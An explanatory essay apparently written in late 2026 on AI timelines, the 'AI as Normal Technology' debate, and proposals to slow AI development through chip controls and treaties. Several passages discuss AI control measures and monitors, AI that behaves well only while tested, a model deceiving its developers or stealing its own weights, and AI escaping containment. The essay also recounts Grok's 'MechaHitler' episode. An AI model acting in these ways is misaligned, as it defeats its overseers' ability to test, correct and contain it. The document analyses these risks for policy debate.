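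The sceptics' position has failed faster in mathematics. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, but the corrections could not explain so large a difference.

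Unlike those problems, the next ones had no known answers. On 8 September, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

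In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their subject. About a week later, Common Dreams wrote that the claim "remains unverified", but some commentators already treat the hypothesis as proved. The proof is written in Lean, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

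If Lean accepts the proof, an error in the reasoning is very unlikely. People still have to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the proof assumes nothing extra, and that it does not exploit a fault in the checking software. These checks are much easier than reading the proof. Mathematicians will take longer to accept it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prize. Until outsiders have finished the checks, it is best to treat the claim as probably correct.

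### From mathematics to everything else

Even without the Riemann Hypothesis, these results refute the claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. Erdil has admitted that he was too cautious about mathematics, saying in the 2025 debate that he had expected AI to take about twice as long to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought it might take ten years for AI companies to earn between $30 billion and $100 billion a year. According to a source quoted by Reuters, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, less than three years after his estimate.

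Mathematics is close to ideal for current training methods, because a computer can easily check a result and failures hurt nobody. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI will succeed at other work with these features, including much of programming and some of AI research. It is weaker evidence that AI will succeed at choosing which drug to develop, where the outcome isn't known for years, or at editing a video, where judges disagree about what is good.

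Supporters of short timelines reply that methods invented for one field often spread. Patel points out that researchers designed the transformer for translation, though it now underlies nearly all language models, and that reasoning models were first trained on school mathematics and simple code. Both turned out to be useful almost everywhere.

Abilities have spread less evenly than methods. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, although the same generation of models was solving research mathematics. A newer model does not always reduce this unevenness. *AI #197*, a newsletter from late 2026, judges GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful.

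This record supports the sceptics less than it might seem. Most of their predictions about checkable work have failed, and the rest, which have not failed, concern work that is hard to score. This may be partly because AI is worse at such work and partly because it is hard to show when a prediction about it has failed. A company's claim of great progress in "judgement" is just as hard to check.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

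Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode released on 27 November. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he thought they would. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. In 2025 he expected remote work alone to be automated in about 2055, so one of the leading sceptics has moved his date at least 15 years earlier in under two years.

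They disagree mainly about whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that it can. In Patel's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years.

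Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027, though he says it could also be 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to speed up after that, probably by a lot. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI did the research. Erdil, who argues for later dates, assumes that many of those weaknesses are separate problems, each needing its own time and resources to solve. If Kokotajlo is right, automating AI research would lead to solutions for the other problems, and what AI cannot do today would be a poor guide to what it can do in 2029.

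Patel also asked for predictions for 2027. He reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, which is bolder than the "slightly more likely than not" that Kokotajlo gave for automated research alone. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online computer game shop, and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil's forecast is striking because he argued in 2025 that movement and everyday planning were the hard part.

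Erdil's predictions are easy to check but do little to show whether he or Kokotajlo is right, since anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 must also expect AI to fold laundry. If AI can do neither of the things Erdil predicted by the end of that year, even he was too optimistic. If it can do both while people still direct AI research, Erdil will have been right so far, but two of the years Kokotajlo considers possible will still be to come.

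The date they share is a better test, though a weak one. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at exactly 50%, Erdil puts it at 20%, and someone today finds the two forecasts equally credible. If the explosion happens before then, that person should think there is about a 71% chance that Kokotajlo's forecast was the better one. If it does not happen, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, they should think there is about a 62% chance that Erdil's was.

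## AI as normal technology: slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Erdil, LeCun and Marcus expect later dates because they think AI still lacks important abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI lacking those abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing fast, because an ability has little effect until people use it. They were puzzled when the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 brought them new supporters, because in their view neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore poor evidence against them. What firms, doctors and officials do with the AI they already have is better evidence.

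### From a new method to a changed factory

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
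| Innovation, which turns the method into a product | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable in real conditions |
| Adoption by a person or firm | People making simple apps with AI | Learning the tool, changing habits and avoiding its risks |
| Diffusion through society | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms and changing norms and laws |

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but according to the economist Paul David, whose history the paper uses, electric power raised measured productivity very little for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts gained very little.

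The large gains came when owners gave machines their own electric motors and rearranged the factory around a production line. That required different buildings, new ways of supervising work, and different hiring and training, since workers had more autonomy. Nobody could design all this in advance, so factories in many industries had to experiment. If AI follows the same pattern, firms that add it without changing how they work should see little benefit at first.

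Some products also take decades to become reliable. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than twenty years. A mistake on the road can kill someone, so companies could expand testing only slowly. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten or private, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

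Caution about adopting AI can be sensible. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

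The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the summer of 2025, disputes the speed limits. It notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that AI needs far more practice because it learns inefficiently from data, and that better AI could learn more efficiently. This is a good objection to treating twenty years as a natural limit, although a teenager has already spent many years learning to see and move. But however quickly a car learned to drive, showing that it is safer than American drivers would take an enormous amount of driving, because they have roughly one fatal accident for every 80 million miles.

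### The argument over who is using AI

The AI Futures Project also objects that hospitals and courts are among the most careful users, while the boldest users will set the pace. A sepsis tool needed committees, contracts and training, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It thinks AI spreads this easily because it is general enough, and in some ways enough like a person, that people can consult it as they would an assistant.

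Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between 12% and 76% reflects differences in what was asked and who was asked.

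Another of their examples partly supports the other side. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, because ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. Removing a menu choice is much easier than reorganising a hospital, but developers can clearly remove some barriers to adoption themselves.

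They also criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Netflix or Facebook, because Netflix required a subscription and Facebook was of little use until a person's friends had joined. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. Growth then picked up again, and in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Few products have spread so widely in under three years. However, the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. A study from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

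### What the figures from 2026 show

Newer figures show that firms are adopting AI steadily. About 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Both figures come from the same Census Bureau question. The share will reach 50% in early 2031 if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in spring 2029 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month. Either would be faster than the adoption of electricity. But a firm that uses AI a little counts the same in these figures as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

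Large companies are adopting AI faster, but there is little sign yet that it raises their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the electricity example, though profit is an imperfect measure of benefit. If AI saves every firm in an industry money and competition forces them to cut prices, customers gain but profits may not change.

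The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software, where AI is strongest. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A gap of about that size would arise if AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to ship it. The extra coding activity can also include code that nobody needs, so the true speed-up may be smaller.

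The AI Futures Project suggests measuring AI's spread by how much people will pay for it instead. By that standard AI is spreading extremely fast. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, double its rate at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic was earning even more. Their combined revenue is still only about a third of 1% of the American economy. It can double several times before it amounts to an economic transformation, so both sides can cite these figures.

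So far the economy as a whole has behaved more as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But the AI Futures Project's case depends less on the average firm than on a few users that could matter far more, namely AI companies, governments and the military.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is a poor concept for predicting AI's effects on the world. Like Pinker, they doubt that anyone can define intelligence clearly enough to measure it on a single scale. They say power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. In that sense modern people are already "superintelligent", and AI is one more tool that extends what they can do.

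Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI systems with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people, whom the systems may easily beat. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that a capable system must become a powerful one, because people decide what it may control. The superintelligence camp mostly expects very capable AI to gain power and hopes to give it the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

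The AI Futures Project responds by citing a 2017 satirical paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size has many dimensions too, and a long thin snake is hard to rank against a human, but a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than both. The group argues that people may likewise disagree about which of two geniuses was cleverer and still recognise an AI far more intelligent than either.

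That answers the complaint about definitions fairly well, but the comparison with AI-assisted people is a harder problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a computer can do little better than accept its moves. If other fields become like chess, a person and an AI together will be as capable as the AI alone, but only because the person approves decisions they cannot judge. The person would still have the formal power to refuse, but little basis for using it.

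Whether other fields become like chess is partly an empirical question. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In its view, skilled people are already close to the limit in both, because so much of the outcome depends on chance.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to lie at the human level. Forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study who was good at it, and each new best method could have looked like the limit at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point, which is that a trained team with simple tools can already use almost all the available information, so more computing power doesn't bring the decisive advantage it brings in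 chess. They never meant that human forecasting has a fixed biological limit, since better polls, training and AI tools can all improve it.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such a test would be weak evidence, because people often give to charity willingly. The result does not show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous, but it is now hard to argue that trained people are near the limit of persuasion in general.

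### Many kinds of control

If people are to withhold power from capable AI, they need ways of doing so that don't cancel its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor reject two extremes. One is to trust the model's own values, and the other is to have a person approve every action, which soon turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses business to a less careful rival. Between these they list many methods that engineers already use:

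- auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring alerts people when it behaves oddly;
- a "least privilege" rule gives it access only to what a task requires;
- a circuit breaker halts it when it passes a preset limit, as stock exchanges now halt trading in a crash;
- designers make its actions reversible where they can, and simpler, more reliable systems watch over the more capable one.

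"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that supervising AI will become a large part of human work. It also predicts that market forces will encourage this supervision, because badly controlled systems make costly mistakes. Its best example is self-driving cars. Waymo has been the most careful of the leading companies and is ahead. Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

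Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to misuse. A request for a persuasive email might come from a salesperson or a criminal, and the model usually has too little information to distinguish them. A model strict enough to stop the criminal would also refuse the salesperson. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training, and give defenders the best AI available to find weaknesses before attackers do.

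"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals speculative, because the true risk may be zero. It argues that a system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. For example, a robot that was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them from a shop would be switched off long before it was allowed to run a factory.

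The AI Futures Project thinks this assumes users and companies are far more careful than they really are. In July 2025 the owner of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told it to avoid political correctness. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. A basic test would have caught the problem, but apparently nobody ran one. The company took Grok down briefly and put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

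Narayanan and Kapoor answer that, among doctors, malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices prevent widespread recklessness. This is convincing for medicine but much less so for social networks, as they concede in their original essay. They write that neither the market nor regulators have made social media safe, partly because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm has done.

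Even careful users would learn little from early tests if a system behaved well only while people were testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, noting that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect lies. The AI Futures Project accepts that such controls are valuable while AI is near the human level, but expects them to fail against something much more capable. It compares them to a good password, which stops an ordinary thief but not a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also check that their staff are loyal, which is closer to alignment than to security. Adding more AI systems to guard the others may not help if the guards are themselves misaligned.

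The disagreement about control therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. Both sides would use the same controls on AI of roughly human ability.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They favour some measures because they would help however AI develops. These include a free press, early-warning systems and mandatory accident reporting, as well as the whistleblower protection and government expertise that both camps want. They would also, more cautiously, encourage competition, publicly released models and a variety of regulators. They admit that encouraging these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and say that policymakers should be ready to change course.

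"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, its term for policies that restrict who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on releasing models publicly. The objection is partly that enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

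"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation could increase the danger. If a handful of companies supplied all powerful AI, a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI in a few hands would have few other defenses if a model were stolen or leaked. Fewer independent researchers could study the models, and the companies or governments in charge would hold a great deal of power. That concentration of power matters most to people who share the paper's outlook, because they worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own.

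The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading a technology widely makes it easier to respond to a crisis. It asks whether a government could more easily impose sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The restrictions it has in mind apply to the largest developers, or to countries that agree to slow down together. It says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone.

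That distinction weakens part of the case against drastic measures. A licensing system concentrates the most powerful AI by deciding who may have it, whereas an agreed halt limits how powerful anyone's AI becomes. The argument about one flaw in a shared model therefore hardly applies to a halt, though the objection about intrusive enforcement still does.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to justify restricting people's freedom. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because so many have happened, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same problem. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%, but few people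 conclude that governments should ignore the risk. The group also notes that in early 2020 some commentators dismissed a pandemic as speculative because the virus had not yet spread far beyond China.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that in such cases governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is a better rule than relying on either probability or precedent. Most of their programme meets it easily, but public release of the most capable models does not. Nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it, so a promise to change course later would do little good.

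### Research inside a laboratory

The most serious challenge to the argument is that AI companies can improve AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Whether 22% or 60% of American firms use AI therefore has almost no bearing on this challenge. Anthropic doesn't need a regulator's approval to use a coding agent, and its staff are among the most skilled users in the world. The AI Futures Project makes this point in its reply, and adds that a company that had built superintelligence could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. In February 2026 Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading American companies had begun to automate large parts of their research. He expected their effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with nearly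 all the growth coming from AI. METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is the best evidence so far that the challenge is real.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor questioned whether more research would bring proportionally more progress. AI researchers have often crowded around fashionable ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay also cites a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no such moment, but says this offers little comfort because smooth growth can still be extremely fast.

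"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory, where self-improvement cannot remove them. A system cannot learn how a drug affects patients, or how an economic policy works, by redesigning its own software. Learning these things requires experiments, which take time and need people's permission. The AI Futures Project expects better AI to learn more from existing data, and points out that ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of conversations a day. Some of the necessary knowledge may be in those conversations, but they cannot contain evidence of the long-term effects of a drug that no one has taken.

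"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the speed of development matters less because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. This answer is the weakest, because a company that lets AI agents write its code, run its experiments and use its chips has already deployed them. The usual outside checks don't apply to this internal use, which has no customer to complain, no insurer and often no regulator who knows about it. If such a system deceived its developers or stole its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), the harm could begin before the product had any users. The paper's own controls, such as least privilege and monitoring, would be needed first in the laboratory, where, under its theory, companies face the least outside pressure to adopt them.

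The challenge weakens their economic forecast much less, since hospitals and courts could still take decades to change. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a person can consistently accept one without the other. Someone who accepts only the economic argument would expect ordinary life to change slowly but would still want close oversight of what AI companies do internally.

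### Whether the authors have changed their minds

The authors' main conclusions have not changed since 2025, but they now describe the limits of their theory differently. In September 2025 they wrote that the theory held even if AI learned to improve itself, and that researchers were nowhere near achieving this. In a footnote, they said their theory was more likely to be wrong if it happened. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of Narayanan's July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, includes this caveat in the opening argument. Narayanan called the theory correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement", and said that people should take that possibility seriously.

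Narayanan still said that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job, though the jobs of the future will be radically different. He hopes for "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI achieve together what neither could alone. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for his view, because he appears to foresee something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title.

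Narayanan and Kapoor's other writing in 2026 was firmer. *At a glance* lists an essay of theirs from May on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance". In June they wrote that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. The August claim is about what AI can do now, so a better model could overturn it within months.

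All of these appeared before METR's report on Anthropic. The report describes a gradual acceleration, as "AI as Normal Technology" predicted, so it does not clearly meet Narayanan's condition of a "discontinuity". But the AI Futures Project also expects a smooth curve. If AI research became twice as fast, then four times, then ten, there might never be a particular day on which the theory stopped applying, so the condition needs a numerical threshold to be of much use. The paper's authors plan to provide something like one by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a field. To warn of self-improvement, the system would have to cover the unreleased models that companies use in their own research.

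## How development could be slowed: chips, verification and treaties

AI companies can use new models internally before selling them, so a deliberate slowdown would have to limit the chips, training runs and research that produce those models, or how companies use them in their own research. Several groups have published detailed plans for a slowdown since 2025, but they disagree about what to limit and how long the limits could hold.

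### What a slowdown could limit

Governments could cap the number of AI chips that a company or country may own, or allow them only in registered data centres. They could cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. They could also ban or slow research on better algorithms. Limits on deployment would restrict who may use a finished model, and could stop a company from using its newest model to build the next one.

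Most designs start with computing power because it is easy to count. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a thousand of them would take about a month to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long they ran, can work out the largest training run it could have completed. But LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that computing power is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. It recommends using a threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and updating it as algorithms improve.

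### The few companies that make AI chips

Control is conceivable because an advanced chip depends on a handful of companies, and governments could intervene at each step.

| Step | Main companies | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US), Huawei (China) | Allow sales only to licensed customers |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only seller of the most advanced type | Refuse machines to unregistered factories |
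| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), Intel (US), SMIC (China) | Station inspectors to count the chips that leave |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Compare memory sales with the number of chips declared |
| Installation | Cloud and AI companies | Register data centres and check serial numbers |

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander calls control of new chips "easy", because all the chip designers and factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. Control is easy only if the American and Chinese governments both take part. China designs and manufactures its own AI chips. The United States and its allies can slow production there by withholding chipmaking machines and memory, but they cannot count the chips a Chinese factory makes without permission to enter it.

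### How inspectors could check compliance

The owner of a registered data centre would declare its chips and what they are used for, and inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the factories' sales records. If factories had shipped 100,000 chips to a country and inspectors found 97,000, someone would have to account for the other 3,000.

Electricity use provides a check on AI training that does not depend on anyone's records. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and is hard to hide. A site with 1,000 draws only 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, but can still do 10²⁴ operations in a month. Monitoring electricity use can therefore help enforce a high limit on training computation, but enforcing a low limit depends on knowing where the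 chips are.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires much less communication between chips than training a large one. Governments could therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips, or attach devices that record the traffic. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because it is a form of training that consists largely of running a model. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. He discloses that he has recommended grants to organisations building it. Nobody has yet tested much of it against a government determined to cheat.

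Some violations barely involve hardware. A better algorithm can fit on a few pages, so limits on research would depend on interviews with scientists and protection for whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries could do the checking. In choosing inspectors, governments would have to weigh political acceptability and the risk of leaked secrets against their need for confidence that the other side is complying.

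Developers could also host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a limited version of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring evaluators with "employee-like access", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Several imperfect checks can work well together. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Combining checks helps less if one trick can defeat them all, such as bribing the official who collects the results.

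### A treaty with a low limit

The strictest of the detailed designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require its approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission. The two countries would form an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate verification. Members would pressure outsiders through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would directly disrupt a project as a last resort.

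The limit is lower than the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

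*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The maximum is 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI's draft also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations and regulates any group of more than 16 H100s. Running continuously, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

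The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. According to the draft, the drawbacks are that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, investors would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets.

### Better algorithms weaken a cap

A cap on computing power limits what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. More efficient algorithms also make models more capable, as Peter Barnett (2025), a co-author of MIRI's draft, points out. If they keep improving, a capability that was once out of reach will eventually fit under the cap:

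years until it fits = log(computing power first needed ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Computing power first needed | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 times the cap | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |

Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold yearly gain in their growth model but also listed estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold, so the last column assumes unusually rapid progress. Even at the threefold rate, a system that first needed 10²⁷ operations would fit under MIRI's cap in about six years, while the treaty might have to last for decades.

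The cap would slow algorithmic progress, since researchers could no longer test ideas on the largest models, so the threefold rate might be too high under a strict cap. But companies could use millions of copies of their existing models to develop better algorithms, which would push the rate up. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

Regulators could respond by lowering the cap. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would set the limits, receive usage reports directly from chips, and be able to lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms. If a cap of 10²⁴ were cut to a third of its level each year, it would reach 10²² after a little over four years. Then 16 chips could exceed the cap in under three weeks, and inspectors would have to monitor university departments and small businesses. Alexander warns that an agreement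 between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model.

### Limiting research, and what that costs

MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to enforce. The second category includes research on training one model on many scattered computers, which would let a developer avoid large data centres. If the ban reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, a capability that needed 1,000 times the cap would fit under it after 17 years instead of six.

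This would seriously restrict science. An algorithm that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for one that helps diagnose cancer, so officials would have to decide which ideas people may pursue and publish. They would also need the power to question scientists and examine their work, which a government could abuse to control people it disliked. In its draft, MIRI describes its restrictions as narrowly targeted and acknowledges some risk of authoritarianism, but considers the present course riskier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* does not specify where the line between permitted and prohibited research should be, so it is hard to judge how narrow the ban would be in practice.

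### Plan A: a slower route to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 rather than holding it off indefinitely. The project calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The two countries first take control of new chips and trace existing ones, then move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models there, but only up to a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI is roughly as capable as the most gifted people. They then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, while guards, monitoring and very slow network connections keep the systems from escaping. Around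 2040, if researchers are very certain that the AI is aligned, governments give it control of their most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Alexander would be willing to wait until 2100 if the aligned AI advised it.

Plan A also treats going too slowly before that handover as a danger, because treaties tend to collapse eventually, a hidden project might catch up, and better technology makes cheating easier. So the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

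It also differs from MIRI's treaty by making all AI research public. This would help inspectors and give companies little reason to pay for improvements that their competitors would get free. But people working on a hidden project could read the same papers, so the plan also has to limit dangerous algorithmic progress.

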